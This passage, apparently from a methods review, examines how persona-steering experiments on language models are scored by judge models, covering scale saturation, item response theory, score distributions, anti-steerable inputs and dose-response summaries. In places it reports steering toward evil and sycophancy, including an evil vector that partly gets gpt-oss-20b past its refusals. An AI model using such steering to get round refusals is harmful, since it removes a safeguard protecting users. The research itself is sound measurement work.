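A plateau at the top of the curve is just as ambiguous, since either the model or the judge's scale may have saturated. For example, scores of 60, 80, 100, 100 and 100 at five increasing doses could mean that the trait's latent expression stopped rising at 100 and the judge reported it accurately, or that the expression rose to 120 and then 140 but the judge could not score above 100. Both kinds of saturation can also occur on the same curve.

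Measurements from inside the model can help. Kelkar and colleagues gave two models questions with a sycophantic and an honest option, and recorded the log-odds between the options as well as how often the model preferred the sycophantic one. Without steering, Qwen 3 32B preferred it 84 percent of the time, with average log-odds of 3.00. Four of the role vectors they tested on it had these effects:

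| Role vector | Coefficient | Change in log-odds | Change in sycophancy rate (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Devil's Advocate | 200 | −2.27 | −16.6 |
| Skeptic | 200 | −1.82 | −18.1 |
| Judge | 200 | −1.70 | −4.4 |
| Peacekeeper | −200 | −0.71 | +0.1 |

Subtracting the Peacekeeper vector moved the log-odds by 0.71 and left the rate where it was. The rate changes only when an item crosses from one side of zero to the other, so it misses movement that stops short of the line. That also explains how the Skeptic and Judge vectors could have similar effects on the log-odds but very different effects on the rate. (Ten random vectors at a coefficient of −200 lowered the log-odds by 1.10 on average, so the Peacekeeper result may have nothing to do with that role. It still shows that the rate can stand still while the model changes.)

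The corresponding test for a judge's trait score is to plot the log-odds of prewritten answers at the same doses. If the log-odds keep rising where the scores are flat, the model is still responding to the vector. The flat scores could then come from the limits of the judge's scale or from text that has stopped changing. In the cruelty example, the log-odds of the target concept rise from 3.7 to 5.6 between α = 4 and 5, but only about two tokens in a hundred change from one concept to the other. A reader would hardly notice the difference, and a judge might not either, even with an unlimited scale.

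Testing the scale itself requires a comparison of the texts. Several observations, taken together, would narrow down the cause of a flat or falling curve:

| Observation | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| Readers who compare answers from two doses side by side consistently find the stronger dose more extreme, although the scores are equal | The scale has saturated |
| The log-odds level off at the same dose as the scores, and readers see no difference | The model has saturated |
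| The log-odds keep rising, but readers see no difference | The generated text has saturated |
| Next-token probabilities are almost the same for unrelated prompts | The model is near the large-α limit |
| The mean falls, but the scores of intelligible answers do not | Garbled text is pulling the mean down |

Computing the log-odds and the next-token probabilities requires access to the model's output probabilities, which anyone who can steer a model already has. The other checks need only the generated answers and their scores.

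## How a judge model turns a response into a trait score

In most persona steering experiments, the judge generates a single token rather than a written assessment of the answer. The trait score comes from the probabilities the judge assigns to the candidates for that token.

### From one token to a number

Jin and colleagues describe the score as a log-probability-weighted expectation. The code released with *Persona Vectors* computes it from the 20 most probable tokens. It keeps the whole numbers from 0 to 100 and discards everything else. If pᵢ is the probability of the number i, the score is

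S = Σ i·pᵢ / Σ pᵢ

where both sums run over the numbers it kept. If their probabilities add up to less than 0.25, the code records no score. (The method needs a judge whose vocabulary holds every number up to 100 as a single token, as GPT-4.1-mini's does.)

Suppose the judge reads a fairly sycophantic answer and assigns these probabilities:

| Token | Probability | Number × probability |
|---|---|---|
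| 70 | 0.10 | 7.00 |
| 75 | 0.20 | 15.00 |
| 80 | 0.35 | 28.00 |
| 85 | 0.25 | 21.25 |
| All other tokens (no numbers among the top 20) | 0.10 | |

The numbers have a total probability of 0.90 and a weighted sum of 71.25, so the score is 71.25 / 0.90 = 79.2.

The 0.25 rule matters most for refusals. Under the judge prompt in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026), the judge must respond with the word REFUSAL if the model refused, and otherwise with a number. Suppose the judge assigns a probability of 0.70 to the first token of REFUSAL, 0.20 to the number 0 and 0.10 to the number 20. The numbers total 0.30, which is above 0.25, so the answer gets a low score of 2 / 0.30 = 6.7. If the refusal token had 0.80 instead, the numbers would total only 0.20, and the answer would have no score and would drop out of the average. For a trait like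 evil, where an unsteered model may refuse often, the rule helps determine which answers are included in the baseline.

### Why decimals do not make equal intervals

A trait score of 79.2 gets its decimal from averaging whole-number labels, not from fine-grained measurement. Equal gaps between average scores represent equal differences in the trait only if equal gaps between the labels do too.

Weighting each possible score by the judge's probability for it makes the trait score change more smoothly. If the judge's probabilities shift from 0.55 on 80 and 0.45 on 85 to the reverse, the most probable score jumps by five points, while the weighted score moves only from 82.25 to 82.75. Small changes in an answer can therefore show up in the weighted score, which helps with ranking similar answers.

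Taking a probability-weighted average of the judge's possible scores for a single answer already assumes that the distances between those scores are meaningful. Suppose the judge splits its probability evenly between 50 and 90 for answer A, and puts all of it on 72 for answer B. A scores 70 and B scores 72. Now replace every number x with x²/100, which keeps the numbers in the same order. The 50 becomes 25, the 90 becomes 81 and the 72 becomes 51.8, so A now scores higher than B, at 53 to 51.8.

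The weighted score also mixes the strength of the trait with the judge's uncertainty. An answer scores 50 whether the judge puts all its probability on 50 or splits it evenly between 0 and 100. In the first case the answer is presumably moderate, while in the second it may be sarcastic or otherwise ambiguous.

### The graded response model

How a judge maps a trait to a score determines whether equal changes in the trait produce equal changes in the score. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, model this mapping with item response theory, a tool from educational testing that infers a student's unobservable ability from answers to exam questions. The theory's graded response model covers questions with several ordered grades. Here the judge's prompt replaces the exam question, and the response being evaluated replaces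 the student.

Let θ be the latent expression of the trait in a response. The model supposes that each rating begins as a continuous value, Z = θ + noise, where the noise follows a logistic distribution (a bell curve much like the normal one). The judge's scale has a threshold b_k for each grade k above the lowest, and the response gets the highest grade whose threshold Z reaches. The chance of a grade Y of at least k is then

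P(Y ≥ k | θ) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b_k)))

At θ = b_k this chance is one half. When the discrimination, a, is large, there is little noise and the chance climbs steeply as θ passes the threshold. (Choi and colleagues write α for discrimination, but here α is the steering coefficient.) The chance of getting exactly grade k is the chance of getting at least k minus the chance of getting at least the next grade up.

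For example, a judge with five grades (0, 25, 50, 75 and 100) has four thresholds, and each one a response passes adds 25 points. The expected score is therefore 25 times the sum of the chances of passing each threshold. With a discrimination of 2 and thresholds at −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, a response with θ = −0.5 has chances of 0.881, 0.500, 0.119 and 0.018, which give an expected score of about 38. At θ = 0.5, the expected score is about 62.

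The table below shows how much the expected score rises for equal steps in θ. The last column is for a second judge with the same discrimination but thresholds at −1.5, −1.3, −1.1 and 1.5. This judge tends to give a response 75 once it shows a little of the trait, but 100 only once it shows much more.

| Step in θ | Rise with evenly spaced thresholds | Rise with bunched thresholds |
|---|---|---|
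| −1.5 to −0.5 | 22.0 | 32.1 |
| −0.5 to 0.5 | 24.1 | 13.4 |
| 0.5 to 1.5 | 22.0 | 11.3 |
| 1.5 to 2.5 | 12.5 | 9.8 |
| 2.5 to 3.5 | 3.0 | 2.6 |

With evenly spaced thresholds, the same latent step raises the score by 24.1 points in the middle of the scale and 3.0 near the top, a factor of eight. The compression starts well before the ceiling, since the step that begins at a score of 84 adds only 12.5 points. With bunched thresholds, each step adds less than the one before it. If each unit of the steering coefficient raised θ by the same amount, this judge's curve would seem to saturate from the beginning.

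The usual trait rubric describes only the two ends of the scale, so it does not guard against scores bunching. If the judge's token probabilities followed the graded response model, the weighted score in this example would be the expected score. Weighting would remove the randomness of picking one grade but not the uneven spacing.

The size of a unit on the latent scale is arbitrary, because doubling every θ and every threshold while halving the discrimination changes no prediction. Choi and colleagues set the unit by assuming that θ has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1 in each dataset. One unit is then roughly the spread of the responses in that dataset, and it need not equal one unit for another trait. The spacing along θ also depends on the assumption that the noise is the same size everywhere on the scale. If a judge is noisier in the middle than at the ends, the fitted distances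 will be wrong. Fitting such a model to steering scores therefore replaces the assumption of equal intervals between scores with an assumption about noise, which is often more plausible.

### How seven judges behaved

Choi and colleagues fitted the model to seven judges, including GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and two Llama 4 models. The judges rated news summaries, lines of dialogue, chatbot answers and generated images on scales with 2 to 11 grades. Each judge rated every item under four versions of the prompt: the original, one with typos, one with extra line breaks and one with a few synonyms. These versions serve the same role as different exam questions about the same item.

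The study used two tests of consistency. Marginal reliability is the share of variation in the estimated θ that reflects differences between items and not uncertainty in the estimates:

ρ = variance of the estimates / (variance of the estimates + average squared uncertainty)

Choi and colleagues required ρ to be at least 0.7 and C_V to be no more than 0.1. C_V measures how much the spread of θ among items with the same grade changes between prompt versions. No judge passed both tests on every criterion. Small changes in prompt wording hardly affected GPT-4o's ratings of summary fluency (C_V of 0.06), but they strongly affected those of GPT-4o-mini (0.60), the closest relative of GPT-4.1-mini in the study.

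Scores were more reliable with five grades than with three, but seven grades brought no consistent further gain. On three criteria for dialogue, a three-grade scale gave reliabilities between 0.57 and 0.87, depending on judge and criterion. They rose to between 0.90 and 0.95 with five grades and ranged from 0.81 to 0.97 with seven. The lowest values in the study, 0.34 to 0.53, came from a yes-or-no question about whether a line of dialogue was understandable.

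This comparison is imperfect. The printed baseline prompt gives a scale of 1 to 5 for these three criteria in its instructions but 1 to 3 in its output format, and that contradiction alone could lower reliability. Reliability here also means agreement among four nearly identical prompts. A judge with badly bunched thresholds could score very well on it, because the thresholds would be bunched the same way each time. The change from three grades to seven is also little guide to what happens on a scale with 101.

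More detailed instructions tended to make the judges less sensitive to wording. Choi and colleagues also recommend asking the judge to reason before it gives a number, which the one-token protocol rules out. Reasoning first lowered C_V on some criteria for GPT-4o (from 0.10 to 0.01 for naturalness) but raised it on all five for GPT-4o-mini (from 0.21 to 0.47 for naturalness). Omitting the reasoning may therefore do little harm when the judge is a small model.

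Choi and colleagues then compared the judges with human raters. For each, they measured the gap in θ between the typical item with the highest grade and the typical item with the lowest. In the text tasks the judges' gap was between 0.96 and 3.19 times the human gap, and nearly always larger. Since the judges' θ rose along with the human scores, they conclude that judges and humans perceive the same quality on different scales, and suggest that rescaling could partly correct the difference. (For images, θ sometimes fell as human scores rose, and they suspect that the judges were rating something else.)

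The result could reflect how often each rater uses the end grades. If θ is normally distributed and a judge gives its lowest and highest grades only to the most extreme 1 percent of items at each end, the gap is about 5.2. If another rater gives them to the most extreme 20 percent at each end, the gap is about 2.6, even if both raters rank the items identically. "The same quality" may also be too strong, because the correlations between judge and human scores in the text tasks were only 0.2 to 0.5.

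### A judge that hardly used the middle

None of those tasks involved persona traits, but Moskvoretskii and colleagues measured steering toward evil with two judges, GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. They built vectors for OLMo-3-7B, an open model that had not yet had chat training, from three kinds of text: descriptions of an evil character, dialogues and short stories. The gains below are for dialogue test prompts. Each judge also selected the answers used to build its own vectors, so the last column gives the cosine similarity between the two vectors in each row, where 1 means the same direction.

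| Text used to build the vector | Gain, GPT-4.1-mini | Gain, DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Similarity of the two vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Descriptions | 21.5 | 31.8 | 0.994 |
| Dialogues | 18.8 | 46.3 | 0.928 |
| Stories | 25.5 | 32.4 | 0.983 |

Dialogues produced the weakest vector according to GPT-4.1-mini's scores and the strongest according to DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. The vectors and sampled answers also differed between the two runs, so the judges may not explain the whole change in ranking. But the two vectors built from descriptions were almost identical, and their gains still differed by 10 points. On test prompts written as descriptions, the difference was reversed, with gains of 11.2 points from GPT-4.1-mini and 8.2 from DeepSeek-V4-Flash, so neither judge was consistently harsher.

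The standard deviations suggest a reason, which is that few answers received intermediate scores. For the dialogue vector, DeepSeek-V4-Flash gave a mean score of 47.8 with a standard deviation of 48.8. If every answer had scored either 0 or 100, the same mean would have given a standard deviation of 50.0, the largest possible. The average of S(100 − S), where S is an answer's score, equals 47.8 × 52.2 − 48.8², or about 114. For any score between 20 and 80, S(100 − S) is at least 1,600, so at most about 7 percent of the answers can have scored in that range.

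GPT-4.1-mini's scores for its version of the dialogue vector had a mean of about 20 and a standard deviation of roughly 29. The largest standard deviation possible with that mean is 40, so the scores cannot have been nearly as concentrated at the ends of the scale as DeepSeek-V4-Flash's. DeepSeek-V4-Flash was in effect sorting answers into evil and not evil, so its gain is close to a change in the percentage of evil answers. GPT-4.1-mini's gain also includes changes in how evil it rated the answers, although both gains are reported as points on a scale from 0 to 100.

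### Comparing distant pairs

Moskvoretskii and colleagues also checked GPT-4.1-mini against human judgment. Two people compared pairs of answers in which the judge had scored one below 20 and the other above 70. One person agreed with the judge on 109 of 120 pairs and the other on 173 of 190, or 91 percent in both cases. Agreement was lowest for humor, at 87 and 86 percent.

This is decent evidence that the judge can tell a strong expression of a trait from a weak one, but it isn't evidence about the distances between scores. Replacing every score with its square root, or making any other change that preserves their order, would leave the 91 percent unchanged. A judge that only gave scores of 10 and 90 could also pass the test.

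The human check also leaves out the close comparisons that dose-response curves most often need. Feng and colleagues report that the mean score for "outgoing" rises from 85.0 to 97.7 between α = 1 and α = 2, but no pair in the check has both answers in that region. People disagreed with the judge on about one pair in eleven even when the scores were more than 50 points apart, so they would probably disagree more often on close pairs. If the log-odds of agreement are proportional to the gap in scores, and the typical gap in the test was 60 points, agreement would fall from 91 percent to about 60 percent for pairs 10 points apart. This is only an illustration, because it assumes equal intervals on the score scale, but the true figure would be easy to measure.

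Feng and colleagues ran a human check that did include intermediate answers. Three experts rated 200 responses, generated at four steering coefficients, without knowing which coefficient had produced each one. GPT-4.1-mini rated the same responses. Its ratings correlated with the experts' average at 0.91 across the ten traits, and the overall means were almost equal (3.28 and 3.29). However, the check used a 1-to-5 scale and questions adapted from a personality questionnaire, while the paper's main trait scores run from 0 to 100 and come from other questions.

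Two sets of scores can also correlate highly while disagreeing substantially about the size of the differences between responses. In the threshold example, the two invented judges' expected scores correlate at 0.98 over the six levels of θ from −1.5 to 3.5, but between −0.5 and 0.5 one judge's expected score rises by 24.1 points and the other's by 13.4. Feng and colleagues included strongly suppressed and strongly amplified responses, which makes a high correlation easier to reach because the large differences between doses largely determine it. The experts' ratings from 1 to 5 may also be no more evenly spaced than the judge's.

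### Agreement between judges

Feng and colleagues also had Claude 4.5 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat the main measurement on the 0 to 100 scale. Across ten traits and four coefficients, the mean scores of any two of the three judges differ by at most 3.4 points. The three judges agree much more closely than the two in the evil experiment, so the curves are unlikely to reflect a quirk of one company's model.

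It cannot rule out a distortion that all three share. They worked from the same rubric, and they learned from overlapping text what people tend to mean by 70 out of 100. At α = 1, all three give "outgoing" a larger gain than "nervous":

| Judge | Gain, "outgoing" | Gain, "nervous" | "Outgoing" after square roots | "Nervous" after square roots |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 39.6 | 32.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
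| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 39.4 | 33.2 | 2.5 | 3.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 39.4 | 31.6 | 2.5 | 3.0 |

Taking the square root of each mean reverses this order for all three judges, including GPT-4.1-mini. The judges agree on the order both before and after the transformation, so their agreement doesn't show which spacing is right.

Zeng and colleagues made a looser comparison. To avoid paying for an outside judge, they scored their 53 traits with gpt-oss-20b, one of the two models they studied. They checked it against GPT-4.1-mini on three traits by having both judges score the same answers from a third model. They describe the curves as "qualitatively similar", but acknowledge that this check can't rule out correlated bias when gpt-oss-20b scores its own answers.

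Similar curve shapes would not be enough to ensure the same trait labels, because the classification uses fixed cutoffs. For example, a trait counts as natural if it scores at least 70 without steering and gains no more than 10 points. Moving the 70-point cutoff by five points in either direction changed no labels, but moving the 10-point cutoff to 5 or 15 changed as many as 10 of the 53 labels in a model. A judge that stretched or compressed gains by a few points could change a fair number of labels even if the curves kept the same general shape.

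Testing the distances between scores directly would require asking human raters a different question. They could read two pairs of answers, one scored 10 and 30 and the other 75 and 95, and say which pair differs more in the trait. If the scale is interval, raters should not consistently choose either pair. If they regularly chose the higher-scoring pair, a point near the top of the scale would represent more of the trait than a point near the bottom, and the scores would understate steering's effect on traits that start high.

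## What the average score at each coefficient hides

Even if a judge's scores had equal intervals, an average of 200 of them could describe none of the answers. A mean sycophancy score of 60 might come from 200 mildly flattering answers that all score about 60, or from 120 blatantly sycophantic answers that score 100 and 80 that score 0. If a higher coefficient then raises the mean to 70, every answer in the first case may have become a little more sycophantic. In the second case, 20 more answers have become sycophantic and the rest are unchanged, so the curve shows how often the trait appears rather than how strong it is. This second curve is easy to interpret because it is a percentage and doesn't depend on how the judge spaces the middle of the scale.

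### The largest possible spread

The standard deviation helps to tell the two cases apart, because a bounded score limits how large it can be. For any score S between 0 and 100, S² is at most 100S. If the mean is m, the average of S² is therefore at most 100m. The variance is the average of S² minus m², so

standard deviation ≤ √(m(100 − m))

The standard deviation reaches its upper limit for a given mean only if every score is 0 or 100. That limit is 50 at a mean of 50, 49 at a mean of 60 and 21.8 at a mean of 5. Scores spread evenly from 0 to 100 have a standard deviation of 28.9, which is 58 percent of the limit at their mean of 50.

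Zeng and colleagues report an evil score whose spread is close to the limit. They could not build an evil vector from gpt-oss-20b because it refused to write the evil answers, so they took one from a less restrained, fine-tuned version and added it to the original model. The score peaked at 61.61 ± 44.42. They don't define the ±, but it is almost certainly a standard deviation, which can't exceed 48.6 at this mean. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of answers, so a standard error of 44.42 would require a sample of one. If 44.42 were the half-width of a 95 percent interval, the sample could contain at most four answers.

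A standard deviation of 44.42 is 91 percent of the maximum. The same calculation as for DeepSeek-V4-Flash's scores shows that at most a quarter of the answers can have scored between 20 and 80. The rest scored close to one end of the scale or the other. Zeng and colleagues read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before it answers, and found that in some cases it headed toward harmful content and then turned back to a refusal. This suggests why the scores split, and that the evil curve for this model probably measures mainly how often steering gets past refusal.

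Most traits are less extreme. For 22 traits in Qwen3-8B, Zeng and colleagues calculated the standard deviation at each combination of trait, layer and coefficient, with about 200 answers in each. The average was 15.1 and the largest was 44.2. The average also rose with the dose, from 12.2 at α = 0 to 16.9 at α = 2.5, which they interpret as steering making the answers more varied. The rise may partly be due to the bound on scores, because scores have more room to vary as their mean moves away from the floor. A standard deviation of 15 is 69 percent of the largest possible at a mean of 5, but only 30 percent at a mean of 50. Dividing each standard deviation by the largest possible at its mean would make the doses easier to compare.

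### Variation between questions and within them

Scores at both ends of the scale can arise in two ways. The model may give both kinds of answer to every question, or it may always show the trait on some questions and never on others. With 20 questions and ten answers to each, a mean of 60 could have any of these compositions:

| Composition | Standard deviation of all answers | Standard deviation of question averages |
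|---|---|---|
| Every answer scores close to 60 | Near 0 | Near 0 |
| On every question, each answer has a 60 percent chance of scoring 100 and otherwise scores 0 | 49 | 0, apart from sampling noise |
| Answers to 12 questions all score 100, and answers to the other 8 all score 0 | 49 | 49 |

A histogram of all the scores can't distinguish the last two rows. Zeng and colleagues say that the traits with the highest variance, including hallucinating, assertive and neurotic, have "heterogeneous prompt-level responses". That suggests the scores differ between questions, but their standard deviations combine both kinds of variation.

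An experiment's design can also split the scores into two groups. Izawa and colleagues test each trait under five system prompts that encourage it and five neutral ones, so even without steering, the average over all the answers could be near 50 when hardly any answer scored near 50.

### Steep curves that average to a shallow one

When questions respond at different doses, averaging changes the shape of the curve. Suppose that five questions have equally steep S-shaped curves, score = 100/(1 + exp(−8(α − midpoint))), with midpoints half a unit apart:

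| α | Midpoint 0.5 | Midpoint 1.0 | Midpoint 1.5 | Midpoint 2.0 | Midpoint 2.5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| 1.0 | 98 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 30 |
| 1.5 | 100 | 98 | 50 | 2 | 0 | 50 |
| 2.0 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 50 | 2 | 70 |
| 2.5 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 50 | 90 |
| 3.0 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 98 | 100 |

Each question's score rises at 200 points per unit of α at its midpoint, but the average rises almost linearly at only 40 points per unit from α = 0.5 to α = 2.5. A vector that raised every question's score steadily by 40 points per unit would produce nearly the same averages. A straight average curve is therefore no evidence that the model responds linearly to the dose, and a shallow one may reflect differences in the questions' midpoints rather than a weak vector.

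How much the spread in midpoints lowers a fitted slope depends on the range of coefficients. A line fitted from α = 1 to α = 2 has a slope of 40, but the slope would be 96 if all five questions had their midpoint at 1.5. From 0 to 3, the slopes are much closer, at 35 and 43, because every question completes its rise in either case. The difference grows again if some midpoints lie beyond the largest coefficient tested. With midpoints one unit apart, from 0.5 to 4.5, the slope from 0 to 3 is 20.

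If each question's curve is a cumulative normal distribution with spread σ, and the midpoints are normally distributed with standard deviation τ, then the average curve has a spread of exactly √(σ² + τ²). Its steepest slope is therefore that of a single question's curve divided by √(1 + τ²/σ²). If τ is three times σ, each question's curve is about 3.2 times as steep at its midpoint as the average curve is at its own.

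It is less clear how much midpoints vary in practice. In *When is Your LLM Steerable?*, Fan, Cheng and colleagues (2026) collected 1.4 million steered answers across 150 concepts, 50 prompts and three small models. Their judge classified each answer as missing the concept, successfully steered, or no longer addressing the prompt coherently. The range of α that worked shifted widely from concept to concept and less from prompt to prompt. For some concepts, answers went from missing the concept to incoherent within a small range of α, while for others the change was gradual.

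The smaller variation, between prompts, is the one that matters for a single trait's curve. Fan and colleagues may understate it because they left out combinations in which the concept was already present without steering, and the prompts in those combinations need the lowest dose.

*Genesis Steering* (2026) reports thresholds directly, as the median lowest dose at which an output flips from one behavior to the other. For one vector in the Tülu-3-8B model, the medians on five sets of test prompts were 5, 5, 3, 1 and 5. The sets cover jailbreaks, over-refusal and general instructions, which is a wider mix than a persona experiment would normally average over. *Persona Matters* (2026) looks at a different outcome, the quality of short answers, and reports that the effect of persona steering on it depended strongly on question type.

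### Inputs that move the wrong way

On some inputs, steering shifts the model's output in the opposite of the intended direction. For each input in 40 multiple-choice datasets, Tan and colleagues fitted a slope to the difference between the two options' logits as steering strength varied, and called the input anti-steerable if the slope was negative. In several datasets, almost half the inputs were anti-steerable. Datasets with low median slopes often had two distinct clusters of inputs, and sometimes the slopes in one cluster were negative.

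A share near one half is roughly what a vector unrelated to the trait would produce. A vector that mainly pushes the model toward the letter A can produce the same share. It raises the trait where A is the trait-expressing option and lowers it where B is, which gives two clusters of equal size. Tan and colleagues randomised the letters when they built the vectors, but still found that models were easier to steer toward one letter, or toward "Yes" or "No", depending on the dataset. These biases explained a large part of the variation between inputs in some datasets and little in others. Free-text answers have no option letters, so letter bias would not affect a persona curve.

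Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, compared each input with and without steering on 36 datasets in Llama 2 7B Chat. The average effect was positive, but about a third of inputs moved the wrong way. That share ranged from 3 to 50 percent across datasets. For example, if two thirds of inputs rise by 3 and the other third fall by 1.5, the mean still rises by 1.5.

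Two properties of the data used to build the vector predicted how many inputs would move the wrong way. One is how closely the activation differences between paired answers point in the same direction as the vector. The other is how well the two groups of activations separate along the line through their means, measured by

d′ = |difference between the group means| / √(average of the two group variances)

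In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on the same model and datasets, Braun (2025) found that datasets with better agreement and a larger d′ had larger effects and fewer anti-steerable inputs. These measures identify traits likely to have many anti-steerable inputs, but not the inputs themselves.

Newer models show a similar pattern, at least for average effects. *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (Bhattarai and Alhanai, 2026) tested six Qwen 3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models on 38 datasets. Its best predictor of the slope was a signal-to-noise ratio, the squared length of the steering vector divided by the total variance within the two groups. The correlation ranged from 0.69 to 0.82 across models.

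Vector length could account for part of that correlation, because a longer vector raises the signal-to-noise ratio and, unless it is rescaled, the slope. Length probably doesn't explain all of it, because directional agreement, a cosine that doesn't depend on length, correlated with the slope almost as strongly (0.63 to 0.82). Length is also less of a problem for Braun's result on anti-steerable inputs, because lengthening a vector makes a small shift larger without changing its sign.

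Other inputs barely respond to steering. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) reports that about a quarter of prompts resisted steering at standard strengths. A multiplier of 8 shifted the logits for almost all of these prompts, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic. They behave like questions whose dose-response midpoint lies beyond the usable range of coefficients.

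The layer may also be wrong for a particular input. *Where to Steer* (Gadgil, Lin and Lee, 2026) found that choosing the best layer separately for each input raised the average slope by 55 percent in one model and 86 percent in another. Those gains are an upper limit, because the choice of layer used each input's own results.

A curve can fall overall because the whole vector suppresses the trait when added, even without a mixture of inputs. *Inverted Detection and Control in Steering Vectors* (2026) describes directions in the outputs of attention heads (components within a layer) that reliably detect a concept but suppress it when added.

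The one-third figure comes from logits on multiple-choice questions, so it should not be carried over to judge scores. *How Far Can You Steer?* (Raj, 2026) found that effects selected on multiple-choice questions transferred unevenly to free-form answers. The share is also harder to measure with a judge. If all of a question's answers score 0 without steering, its average cannot fall, so some reversals go undetected. Sampling noise also produces false reversals. With ten answers per question and a standard deviation of 15 within each question, the difference between two question averages has a standard error of 6.7 points, and a question that steering doesn't affect will appear to fall about half the time.

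### Distributions, question curves and intervals

The simplest improvement is to plot the distribution of scores at each coefficient along with the mean. The shares of answers scoring below 20, from 20 to 80 and above 80 would be enough to show whether the mean rises because answers express the trait more strongly or because more answers express it. A fourth share, for answers without a score, would show whether refusals are dropping out of the mean. Fan and colleagues plot their three outcomes this way, pooled and for individual concepts and prompts. This requires keeping every score, which Zeng and colleagues did for only 22 of their 53 traits because they added full logging partway through.

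Curves for individual questions show whether the trait appears at different doses for different questions. A grid with a row for each question and a column for each coefficient, shaded by average score, is easier to read than twenty overlapping lines. Sorting the rows by the dose at which each question's average first passes 50 shows how widely the midpoints vary. Single cells will be noisy. If six in ten answers to a question score 100 and the rest score 0, an average of ten answers has a standard error of about 15 points.

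If the claim is about the trait in general and not just those 20 questions, confidence intervals should treat the question as the unit of sampling. In the second row of the earlier table of compositions, the 200 answers are effectively independent, and the 95 percent margin around the mean of 60 is about ±7. In the third row, the ten answers to each question carry no more information than a single answer, so there are effectively 20 observations and the margin is about ±21. A formula that divides by the square root of 200 gives ±7 for both rows.

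A bootstrap handles this without a formula. The experimenter draws 20 questions at random from the original 20, with repeats allowed, and keeps all the answers to each drawn question at every coefficient. The experimenter recalculates the curve and the gain for several thousand such draws and takes the middle 95 percent of the results as the interval. Raj uses 10,000 draws and each multiple-choice example's change from its own unsteered result. Because the same questions appear at every coefficient, stable differences in their starting scores cancel out of the gain, while differences in how they respond to steering remain.

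With only 20 questions, these intervals tend to be roughly 10 percent too narrow. More answers to the same questions would not reduce the margin much. In the third row of the table, a hundred answers per question would leave the margin at ±21, whereas 80 questions with ten answers each would halve it.

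## Reducing a curve to one number

Ranking traits or layers requires one number per curve, and the ranking can depend on which number is used, even when the curves contain no sampling error. For example, the scores for two invented traits both rise from 0 to 100 along equally steep S-shaped curves. The "early" curve passes 50 at α = 1 and the "late" curve at α = 2.5. The table summarises each curve over two ranges of α, using the score at every half unit.

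| Summary | Early, α up to 2.5 | Late, α up to 2.5 | Early, α up to 5 | Late, α up to 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slope | 35.6 | 18.8 | 17.2 | 24.5 |
| Gain at the highest dose | 83.3 | 49.3 | 88.0 | 98.7 |
| Average rise above the unsteered score | 46.4 | 13.5 | 66.7 | 49.3 |
| Highest score | 95.3 | 50.0 | 100.0 | 99.3 |

The early trait looks almost twice as steerable as the late trait when slopes are fitted up to α = 2.5, but the late trait looks more steerable when they are fitted up to α = 5. The extra doses fall on the flat top of the early curve, which lowers its fitted slope, while on the late curve they cover the second half of the rise. Both curves climb at 50 points per unit of α at their steepest, and all four fitted slopes are well below that.

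The gain also reverses, but for a different reason. The early curve is already at 11.9 when α = 0, so it can gain at most 88 points.

The average rise is the area between the curve and the unsteered score, divided by the width of the dose range. It is 3.4 times as large for the early trait as for the late one over the short range, but only 1.4 times as large over the long range. If the doses ran past about 12.8, the late trait would overtake the early one on this measure as well.

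### The midpoint and the plateaus

Both invented curves follow the four-parameter logistic formula:

s(α) = L + (U − L) / (1 + exp(−k(α − m)))

L and U are the lower and upper plateaus, k is the steepness and m is the midpoint, also known as the EC50. At α = m the score is halfway between the plateaus and the curve is at its steepest, with a gradient of k(U − L)/4. The invented traits share L = 0, U = 100 and k = 2, and differ only in m. (Pharmacologists usually put the logarithm of the dose in place of α, so that the curve starts exactly at L when the dose is zero. The version here also works for negative coefficients.)

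The formula separates potency from efficacy. A potent vector needs only a small dose, so its midpoint is low, while a vector with high efficacy can produce a large effect, so its U − L is large. A gain at a single dose mixes the two, so which vector looks better can depend on the dose tested. Suppose the vector for one trait has a midpoint of 1 and levels off at 60, and the vector for another has a midpoint of 2 and levels off at 100, again with L = 0 and k = 2. At α = 1 the first scores 30 and the second 12. Both score about 54 near α = 2.1, and at α = 3 the first scores 59 and the second 88.

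Estimating all four parameters requires doses on both sides of the midpoint and enough of each plateau to locate it. If the experiment stops early in the rise, the data can't separate potency from efficacy. Far below the midpoint, the formula is close to L + (U − L)·exp(k(α − m)), so doubling U − L while raising m by 0.69/k gives nearly the same scores. The software will still print a value for U, but the data barely constrain it.

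The midpoint also depends somewhat on how the judge spaces its scores, since "halfway" means halfway in judge points. Suppose for simplicity that all answers at a given dose get the same score, and replace every score s with 10√s. The new scale still runs from 0 to 100, but its halfway mark corresponds to an old score of 25, which each invented curve reaches 0.55 units before its old midpoint. The midpoints become 0.45 and 1.95. They are still 1.5 apart because the curves have the same shape. The midpoints of curves with different shapes would move by different amounts.

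A logistic curve cannot rise and then fall, so fitting one to an inverted U, or to doses at which the text has broken down, can produce a meaningless midpoint.

### The same vector in chat and in an agent

Pinto's refusal experiments, which supplied the evidence on dose units, were designed to test whether a single gain can describe how steering carries over from chat to agent use. An earlier paper of Pinto's had summarised each model by a gain ratio:

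T = (gain as an agent) / (gain in chat)

A model with T above 1 counted as amplifying the steering, and one with T below 1 as attenuating it. The new study measured whole curves in both settings for eight cases drawn from six models, with 200 prompts per case. The outcome was yes or no, so the results can't be due to the spacing of a 0 to 100 scale.

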